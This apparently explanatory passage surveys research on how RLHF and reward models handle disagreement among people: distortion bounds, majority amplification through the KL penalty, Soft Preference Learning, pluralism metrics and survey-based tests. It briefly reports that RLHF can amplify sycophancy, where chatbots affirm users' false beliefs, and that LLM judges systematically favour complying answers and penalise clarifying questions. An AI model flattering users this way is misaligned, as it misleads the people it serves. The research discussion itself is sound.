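For those who accept the comparison, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the loss can get. They compare the best average benefit that a policy could have provided with the average benefit that the learned policy does provide, and call the worst-case ratio the distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\max_{\pi'} U(\pi')}{U(\pi)}$$

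Here U(π) is people's average benefit from policy π, and the benefit of each answer to each person lies between 0 and 1. Distortion is the ratio for the worst possible population, so a distortion of 1 would mean that no average benefit is lost in any population. In the 80/20 example, which is only one population, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

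$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

when there are many possible answers. (They write κ as β.) A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to one score, achieves this bound. For RLHF without a KL penalty, which simply gives the answer with the highest Borda score, they proved an upper limit equal to the square of the bound:

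| Choice sharpness κ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.5 more | Best achievable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion is between the values in the last two columns. With three or more answers, it is higher than the best achievable value, and for large κ it is at least about κ, which is about twice the best achievable value. The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models, because it ranks models with the same kind of fit.

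The bound comes from a population in which a minority with a strong preference can lose out. Let κ be 10, and suppose that just under 5% of people value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority votes for its answer almost every time, while the majority hardly cares and votes against it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison splits 50–50. The minority's answer provides five times the average benefit of any other, but it can't be identified from the votes, so no method can do better than guess.

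This worst case arises when a small minority has a strong preference and everyone else is nearly indifferent. Many subjective prompts are not like that. When both sides care roughly equally, the answer with more votes also has the higher average utility, so comparisons identify the right answer if the aim is to maximise that average.

### The KL penalty and the reply to Gölz and colleagues

Gölz and colleagues also found that RLHF can do much worse when the trained policy has to stay close to the starting model, with distortion that grows exponentially with κ. Their example has three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, but the starting model almost never gives c, so a policy that stays close to it can only choose between a and b. Most people value c at 1, a at 1/κ and b at 0. A tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0.

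Both a and b usually lose to c, but b can win slightly more often than a because the minority reliably votes for it. The fit then scores b above a, and the trained policy gives b almost every time. With κ at 10, three people in 10,000 are enough to cause this. The average benefit is then 0.0003, whereas always giving a would have provided 0.1, more than 300 times as much. A tiny minority gets the answer it prefers and nearly everyone else is worse off, because the scores mostly reflect comparisons with c, which the chatbot won't give.

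In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and the answers the starting model gives, and is not a basic property of RLHF. In the subtitle, they call RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of answers. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion is proportional to κB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it is proportional to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant. Gölz and colleagues had left that case open. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

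The two results are consistent. In the example with a, b and c, B is enormous because c is vastly more common in the data than in the starting model's answers. Ordinary mismatches matter much less because B is a logarithm. If no answer's frequency differs between the two by a factor of more than four, B is about 1.4. This is reassuring for the remedy in the previous section, where developers deliberately collect more varied answers than the model would normally write. The risk is greater when developers use comparisons of other models' answers, or a ready-made reward model trained on such comparisons, to train a model that writes quite differently.

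*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores, and assumes that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. Its lay summary states that with matching distributions RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", but the theorem is weaker. It allows a loss proportional to κ, which is large when choices are sharp. At κ = 10, even the best method can guarantee only a fifth of the possible average benefit.

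A good average may also hide poor results for some people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that everyone values at 2 with one that half the people value at 3 and half at 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that giving different groups different answers can extend the best achievable bound to every group in a list chosen in advance.

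Richer data could recover some of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator, but not one, are enough to work out what types of people the population contains. Developers could also ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead infers this from how long people take to choose. It models a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. The method assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. If they don't, it could mistake a cautious person's strong preference for a weak one.

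### How training amplifies a majority

The reward model's scores still contain some information about disagreement. Training the policy can remove most of it. Suppose a share p of people prefers A to B. The best Bradley–Terry fit sets the gap between their scores to ln(p/(1 − p)). As the first section explained, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^{r/β}, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Putting the two together gives

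$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In other words, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times p_y^{1/β}, where p_y is the share of people who prefer that answer. Slocum and colleagues proved this for both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to the 100th or the 10th power. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, A's share of the trained model's answers is:

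| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β at 0.1, a 40% minority therefore sees its preferred answer less than 2% of the time, even though the reward model captures the split correctly. Auditors who checked only the reward model's predictions would miss the problem.

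The starting model can weaken the effect. If it answers B 90% of the time, a 60% majority for A leads the trained model to answer A about 87% of the time instead of 98.3%. To cancel out an 80% majority, however, the starting model would have to favour B by about a million to one.

With more than two answers, the formula needs a stronger assumption. Slocum and colleagues assume that each answer's share of first choices follows the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. p_y then becomes the share of people who like answer y best. The example of five people and three colours doesn't fit this assumption. Red is the first choice of only 40% of people, but its small lead in the fitted scores would give it about 95% of the answers at β = 0.1. Training amplifies the lead in the scores, whether or not the leading answer is the majority's favourite.

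A reward model may favour one answer by chance when people have no overall favourite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people whose rankings form a cycle, so that a majority prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. All three colours should then have equal scores, but the randomness of training will probably leave one slightly ahead. At β = 0.1, a chance lead of 0.2 points would give that colour 79% of the answers, although an even split would better reflect people's preferences.

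The exact percentages assume that the fit is exact, that training reaches the best possible policy, and that the two answers compete directly on one prompt. Real training often stops earlier, and a real reward model scores thousands of wordings. When the reward comes from a rubric or another language model, p no longer describes the score, but the policy still multiplies score differences in the same way.

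The direction of the change holds more generally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies chatbots' tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases this tendency if the starting model's affirming answers score higher on average than its other answers. The same reasoning applies to other features of answers. If answers that start from a child's duty score lower on average than the rest, even a little training makes them rarer.

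Measurements of lost variety support the same conclusion, though those here come from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of it with DPO at β = 0.1. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member, the trained model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relative. On two multiple-choice tests, it was more overconfident than before DPO, as the theory predicts for a method that concentrates probability on one option. In 128 attempts at hard mathematics problems, 30–40% of its solutions repeated earlier ones. These measurements don't show how often answers that a minority wanted disappeared, and current models may behave differently.

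### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It keeps the policy's answers likely under the starting model, and it rewards the policy for spreading probability over many answers. Because one weight controls both, a developer who wants the policy to move further from the starting model also has to accept less variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two jobs separate weights:

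$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The entropy H(π) measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π_base) is higher when the policy gives answers that the starting model finds unlikely. With two answers, the best policy is now

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p_y^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting α to 1 removes the exponent on people's preferences, so if the starting model favors neither answer, a 60–40 split among people becomes a 60–40 split among the model's answers.

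In chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with the usual way of getting more variety, which is to raise the sampling temperature so that the model picks less likely words more often. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. Against a wider set of sampling methods, it did better in six. Ordinary DPO produced nonsense at high temperatures, while Soft Preference Learning mostly stayed coherent. It also produced a wider range of positions on 60 political statements. A language model judged most of the variety and the political positions, so these results partly depend on how that model judges difference.

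Whether Soft Preference Learning improved problem solving depended on how many attempts the model had. On hard grade-school math problems, it found at least one correct solution in 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a higher temperature. But on easy problems with a single attempt, its accuracy was 24%, compared with 34% for DPO. The single-attempt result matters more for most chatbot users because they read only one answer.

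The settings that worked best were also far from proportional. In the mathematics experiments, α was only 1.1 or 1.2 times β. With β at 0.1, the formula still gives a 60% majority about 97% of the answers. Setting α to twice β, as in the experiment on political statements, lowers this to 88%. Full proportionality would require α to be ten times β. Slocum and colleagues found that quality starts to fall well before variety peaks, and they suggest that the noise in preference data, discussed in the previous section, may be one reason.

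Proportional answers have another drawback, because the policy doesn't match them to the person asking. If 60% of people want A and the chatbot always gives A, 60% get what they want. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time at random, the share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. People who want B now get it, but only 40% of the time, and people who want A miss out 40% of the time. Soft Preference Learning can still make both views visible across many conversations, which may matter for public opinion.

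## How to measure whose preferences a reward model represents

Before measuring anything, a developer has to decide what the chatbot should do when people disagree and whose judgements count, because the same reward model can pass under one pair of choices and fail under another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) is a survey of 70 works organised around these two choices.

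### Three kinds of pluralism

In the earlier example of the woman with the ageing mother, 73 of 100 people prefer answer A, which focuses on her career and paid care, and 27 prefer answer B, which focuses on her duty. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could handle such a disagreement.

It could present both views in one reply. This is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. To test for it, a researcher collects the positions people hold and checks which of them appear in the reply. Wu and Bodhwani use two ratios:

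$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{people's positions that appear in the reply}}{\text{all of people's positions}} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{people's positions that appear in the reply}}{\text{all positions in the reply}}$$

If people hold four positions and the reply presents two of them plus one they don't hold, coverage is 1/2 and validity is 2/3. Without validity, a model could improve its result by inventing views. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where a reply treats a barely defensible view as equal to a well-supported one.

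Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a perspective that it is given. If the woman writes that her faith makes caring for parents a duty, the reply should reason from there. The test needs independent evidence of what people with that perspective think. Let p_g be the shares of group g choosing each answer, m_0 the model's shares without any description of the group, and m_g its shares with one. For some measure of distance d, Wu and Bodhwani compute

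$$\Delta_g = d(m_0, p_g) - d(m_g, p_g)$$

A positive value means that the description moved the model closer to the group. A model can also move in the group's direction but overshoot and end up further away. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. About 31% of Russians gave that answer, so the prompt took the model from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

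Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would choose it, here A 73% of the time and B 27%. The test compares the model's shares with the population's. Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates a population, for instance to try out a survey. It suits advice less well because random variation doesn't match answers to the people who want them.

A reward model scores replies but doesn't write them, so the tests need adapting. The distributional test is the easiest to apply, because the scores imply what share of people prefer each reply. To test steerability, a researcher can add a description of the user to the prompt and see whether the scores move towards what such users choose. To test Overton pluralism, the researcher can check whether a reply that presents both views scores higher than the one-sided replies. A reward model that predicts the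 73–27 split perfectly could still give the two-sided reply a low score.

### Choosing the reference population

The reference population is the stated set of people whose judgements define success. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. In the first section's example, 73% of all 100 people preferred A, but 60% of the minority-language speakers did. A reward model that predicts 73% is exactly right for the whole group but 13 percentage points too high for the minority-language speakers.

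Sorensen and colleagues point out that there is no obvious choice of population for a chatbot with users everywhere. Researchers have also barely studied some combinations of objective and population. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specified both an objective and an empirically grounded population. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population, so none tested whether replies cover the views held within a particular country or subgroup.

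A close match between a model's responses and a group's views isn't always desirable. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues give the example of matching racist views in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They offer their measure as a way to find failures of representation and advise developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately.

### Turning an opinion survey into a test

Opinion surveys provide questions on which people are known to disagree, and show how many people chose each answer. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, with results for 60 demographic groups in the US. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with results by country.

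Both teams designed their tests for language models, and read off the probability that the model gives each option as its next word. A reward model has no next word. Yang instead has it score each option c as a reply to the question q, then turns the scores into shares with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$m(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

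With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next step compares the model's shares with people's. Many survey questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount" and "not at all". If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that chose "a fair amount" would be closer than one that chose "not at all", and Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects this. They used the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On a question with N ordered options, W can't exceed N − 1, so the alignment score over a set of questions Q is

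$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(p_q, m_q)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where p_q and m_q are people's and the model's shares on question q. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match. For unordered options, Yang replaces W with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order. Durmus and colleagues use that distance throughout.

Consider one question with three ordered options and two reward models:

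| | First option | Second option | Third option | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Opinionated model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Indifferent model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.85 |

W is the sum of the absolute differences between people's running totals and the model's, adding shares from the left. People's totals after the first and second options are 0.5 and 0.8. The opinionated model's are 0.7 and 0.9, so its W is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The indifferent model's are 0.333 and 0.667, so its W is 0.167 + 0.133, which is also 0.3. Dividing by N − 1 = 2 gives 0.15, so both models score 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

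The opinionated and indifferent reward models would train very different chatbots. Suppose the starting model gives the three options equally often and β is 0.1. Training against the opinionated reward model would make the chatbot give the first option more than 99.99% of the time, while training against the indifferent one would leave it unchanged. Anyone who reports an alignment score should therefore also report how concentrated the reward model's shares are and which way they lean.

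### Scale and evenly split groups

The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards. Halving every score of the opinionated model in the table changes its shares to 52/28/20 and raises its alignment from 0.85 to 0.99. Doubling the scores gives shares of 91/7/2 and an alignment of 0.71. The order of the options stays the same in both cases, and the trained chatbot also stays the same if the developer scales β by the same factor.

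The scale of a reward model's scores is meaningful when developers fit the model to individual votes. But training on majority labels inflates the gaps between scores, and survey options look little like the long answers in most preference data, so the scale may not carry over to them. One remedy is to fit a single scaling factor for each model on a separate set of questions and report the alignment with and without it.

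Yang found that overall alignment with participants in the PRISM dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending mostly on which reward model was tested. Yang therefore gives more weight to relative alignment, meaning which groups a model fits better than others, and argues that reward models with the same preference rankings produce the same trained model. This would be true if training used only the order of the scores, but with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also affects how much training changes the model.

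Relative alignment can also mislead, because a reward model that has learned nothing about two groups can seem to represent one much better than the other. For example, a model that gives every option the same score has an alignment of 0.95 with a group whose preferences split 40/30/30, but about 0.63 with a group that splits 80/15/5.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 language models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A", so the study varied the order of the options. With that tendency averaged out, the answers of models without instruction training were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but even they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only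 6 of the 25 questions.

On the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the models also seemed best aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the US, these included people on low incomes. Yang found that reward models fit that group relatively well, which could partly have the same cause. The models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that gives the answer options nearly equal shares. A simple safeguard is to report each group's alignment with the real model alongside its alignment with a model that gives every option an equal share.

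### Groups inside the average

A model can match a population's average preferences exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model that reverses these figures still predicts the correct overall average of 50%, but its error within each group is 0.6, measured by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the group.

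A model can make this mistake only if it has information about which group it is predicting for. An ordinary reward model gives everyone the same score, so at best it predicts 50% for both groups. That prediction again matches the average exactly, but it is off by 30 percentage points for each group. Changing the score to reduce one group's error increases the other's.

Averages over answers can also hide the loss of a minority answer. Suppose the members of a subgroup choose three ordered options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the model assigns them 70%, 30% and 0%. Its alignment score is 0.95, although it leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking rare but credible answers separately.

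Breaking results down by group helps, but estimates of each group's preferences become less certain as the groups get smaller. If 40% of 1,000 respondents choose an answer, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Splitting a sample by age and religion leaves only 30 respondents per group in many cases, and the margin is then about 18 points.

Small samples also make a group look worse represented than it is. Suppose a group is split 50–50 and the model predicts exactly that. In a sample of 100 members, the observed split will differ from the model's prediction by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 19 in a sample of four. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the group with fewer respondents gets the lower alignment score. Minority groups usually have fewer respondents, so a fair comparison uses the same number from every group.

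Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting every subgroup result with the number of respondents and an estimate of its uncertainty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' choices often express no real preference, which could also make the results unreliable. It suggests using the consistency of a person's attitude to judge how strong a signal their choices provide.

### From survey options to written answers

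People don't usually ask a chatbot to choose between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", so alignment measured on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to conversations. Santurkar and colleagues call this an open question, and Durmus and colleagues warn that surveys written for people have limited validity as tests of language models.

A reward model's opinions are also hard to isolate because developers train it on full answers that differ in accuracy, tone and length as well as in opinion. If a model scores "it depends on the situation" above "morally unacceptable", the higher score may reflect the opinion or a preference for cautious wording on any topic. Yang's method avoids the common problem of refusals, because a reward model always returns a number, but the main experiments used only one question format.

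A closer test would have the reward model score full answers. For the question about the mother, a researcher could write several pairs of answers that take the two positions and match them for length, detail and politeness. She could then ask people from the reference population to choose between them, and compare the share who choose each position with the model's share. This costs more than reusing a survey, but it is closer to training, where the reward model compares answers that are all competent.

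### Simulated respondents

Because surveying people is expensive, researchers sometimes have a language model answer as a member of a group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how well this works. They used existing five-point ratings from 971 people, who judged how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite work emails are. Each of 23 open-weight models rated the same texts, first with no description of a person, then with a profile that gave one or two of gender, age, race and education. The researchers used the Wasserstein-based score described above to compare each model's spread of ratings with the matching group's.

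Without a demographic profile, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have had no instruction training. It improved five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, worsened five and made no difference to two. The average score of the instruction-tuned models hardly changed, but the effect differed by group. With profiles, these models matched White raters and men slightly better, and matched women, Black raters and Asian raters worse. The score for Black raters fell by 0.033 over the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest fall, 0.087, came when the profile described a Black woman.

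The average offensiveness ratings suggest why. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group really differed from the average of all raters, and how far its profile moved the instruction-tuned models:

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

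Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, and the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models raised them. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile brings out a stereotype of the group.

The base models don't seem to have much better knowledge of the groups. They initially rated the comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered those ratings, bringing them closer to nearly everyone's. For politeness, the models' initial ratings were too low, and profiles mostly raised them. This improved the match, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed.

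Occhipinti and colleagues read the models' ratings from the probabilities of the option letters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found such probabilities badly calibrated. Models given a description of a biased coin matched its odds much better when they stated percentages or wrote out 30 flips than when their odds were read from these probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for this reason. Occhipinti and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also checking how often the model's most likely rating was the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on how sharp the probabilities are. By this measure, the instruction-tuned models again gained almost nothing on average.

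The study covers three English rating tasks, none of which involved choosing between chatbot answers. It still gives good reason not to use simulated members of a group as evidence that a reward model represents that group. If the reward model and the simulated respondents shared a stereotype, they would agree, and the reward model would pass the test because of that stereotype.

### Ranking accuracy, calibration and coverage

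Developers most often judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. This is easy to compute from ordinary preference data, but it reveals little about disagreement. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, any reward model that puts A ahead is right 73% of the time, whatever the size of the gap:

| A's lead in score | Predicted share for A | Ranking accuracy | Average log loss |
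|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.86 |

If the test data contain only majority votes, all three models score 100%. Computing accuracy separately for each group is more informative, and in the first section's example it would be 60% for minority-language speakers and 74% for everyone else. Per-group accuracy still only measures fit to recorded choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on data like the training data doesn't guarantee a well-aligned chatbot, and that several evaluation studies recommend also testing the policies that a reward model produces.

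A reward model is calibrated if the shares it predicts match the votes. The last column of the table gives one measure of this, the average of the training loss from the first section, which is lowest for the model that predicts the true split. To check calibration, researchers need several judgements on the same pair of answers, such as those in Community Alignment. Even ten votes are too few to judge a single pair, since the margin of error on a 73% share is about 27 points. Researchers can instead pool the pairs and check that people choose the first answer about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. But pooling can hide opposite errors on different topics or for different groups.

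Calibration is the best of these measures for checking whether the scores reflect a disagreement correctly. Researchers have to check the chatbot's replies separately, because training can amplify the majority's preference even when the scores are well calibrated.

Viewpoint coverage measures whose preferences a reward model represents. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes OvertonBench, which has 60 questions, 45 of them from PRISM, and the opinions that people wrote about each one. The benchmark groups these people by opinion. A language model then estimates, from 1 to 5, how well a reply would represent each person, and the benchmark averages the estimates within each group before combining them. PluralEval, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) summarises, extracts the separate opinions from natural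 discussions and has a model judge which ones a reply expresses.

A reply can be neutral in tone without covering the relevant viewpoints. For example, a reply to a woman weighing her career against her duty to her mother could tell her that only she can decide, without discussing either consideration. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models that score higher on OvertonBench, which measures coverage of viewpoints, tend to be somewhat less politically neutral.

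To measure a reward model's coverage, a researcher can have it pick the best of several replies to each question and check which viewpoints the chosen replies cover. The result depends on the judge that identifies those viewpoints. Nie and colleagues tested whether language models can tell opinions apart, using 3,810 arguments that express 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics. The models tended to count more viewpoints in a passage than it contained, and they misread concessions. A judge with the same weakness could treat "duty matters, of course, but you have your own life to lead" as representing people who put duty first. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against human assessments, particularly for perspectives the judge may not know well.

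## Evidence on prompts where people reasonably disagree

Several studies from 2024 to 2026 suggest that reward models fit people's judgements less well where people disagree, although in principle a model can predict a 55–45 split as accurately as a 95–5 one. It is hard to say how much worse the fit is, because some of the usual measures get worse on contested prompts even if the model's errors stay the same size, and some of the disagreement may come from careless judgements.

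### Fit on contested prompts

In an early attempt to measure the problem, Padmakumar and colleagues asked their three annotators to guess how ten people would vote on each of the 150 pairs of answers described in the first section, and averaged the guesses. They compared these estimates with the predictions of the Open Assistant project's reward model, the most downloaded one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the time. The model had not been trained on two of the six datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback.

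| Prompts | Pairs | Correlation with estimated votes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 26 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 16 |
| Several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets | 34 | 0.251 | 28 |
| One correct answer, unfamiliar datasets | 10 | 0.694 | 20 |

With this many pairs, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as that between 0.572 and 0.802 (p is about 0.01 if the pairs are independent). The comparison on unfamiliar datasets is much less certain, because a correlation of 0.694 from ten pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.92, which includes 0.251.

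The results don't support Padmakumar and colleagues' claim that near-paraphrases are a second kind of hard case. The correlation was 0.631 on the 26 pairs of near-paraphrases and 0.640 on the rest, and the average error was lower on the near-paraphrases, at 18 points compared with 24. The reward model is also small and now old, and three people's guesses about ten voters are a weak substitute for votes, especially if all three misjudge the same group. The team then tried a fix that adds a margin to the training loss, which a later section covers.

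Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used real judgements from many more people. They selected about 26,000 open-ended English prompts from recorded conversations with GPT-4 models and chose 50 of them to study closely. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements across all the prompts.

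Six reward models scored 750 answers that people had also rated. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM agreed best with people, with a rank correlation of 0.462 between its scores and the average human rating. On the 16% of answers that people disagreed about most, its correlation fell to 0.323. On the most disputed 2% it was about zero, but that group contains just 15 answers, too few to say much about any model. Another reward model, from the Skywork series, fell only from 0.386 to 0.353 on the most disputed 16%.

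Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated where people disagree. But they measured how well the models' scores correlate with average ratings, and this correlation falls when the average ratings are close together, even if the model is no less accurate. Suppose a model's predictions of average ratings are typically off by half a point. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the correlation is 0.83, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, it is 0.45.

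Selecting disputed answers brings their average ratings closer together. Jiang and colleagues ranked answers by entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and evenly spread ratings always average 3. The correlation would therefore fall even for a model that had learned people's average ratings quite well. The same applies to their second test, on answers of similar quality, because they built that set by removing answers with unusually high or low ratings.

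This objection applies less to the average errors in Padmakumar and colleagues' table, which also rose on prompts with several correct answers. A better test would compare the share of people who chose each answer in the 500 pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data with the share each reward model predicts.

### How large a gap reward models give contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment) examines how decisively a reward model separates two answers when people disagree. It uses the individual votes behind MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2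 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more agreement than the annotators had shown.

The researchers trained their own reward models on a language model with 8 billion parameters. One type learned to predict the combined 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2, and its average gaps between two answers were:

| Pairs in HelpSteer2 | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
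| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

A contested pair may still have a clear majority preference, so a reward gap of zero would be wrong for many such pairs. The gap in the third row is harder to justify. On those pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, yet the reward model scored the two answers almost as far apart as on pairs nobody disputed.

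Training reward models on every vote instead of the combined label made their predictions less confident overall. On undisputed pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still treated contested pairs much like undisputed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether developers could use a small gap in score to identify contested pairs. All the single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One likely reason is that ties have even smaller gaps. A single number can't distinguish two answers that everyone likes equally from two that divide people sharply.

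Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. One picked a winner in 74% of the contested pairs in MultiPref, compared with 73% of the undisputed ones. When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In all 21 cases where the dispute was over complying or refusing, the judge scored the complying answer higher. In another six, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge scored that answer lower in five. As the first section described, developers now use judges like these to train chatbots, so chatbots can learn to settle such disputes the same way.

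### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues also read through contested pairs to find out what people were disagreeing about. They drew up ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each to test the list. They agreed moderately well with each other (Cohen's κ was 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

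| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
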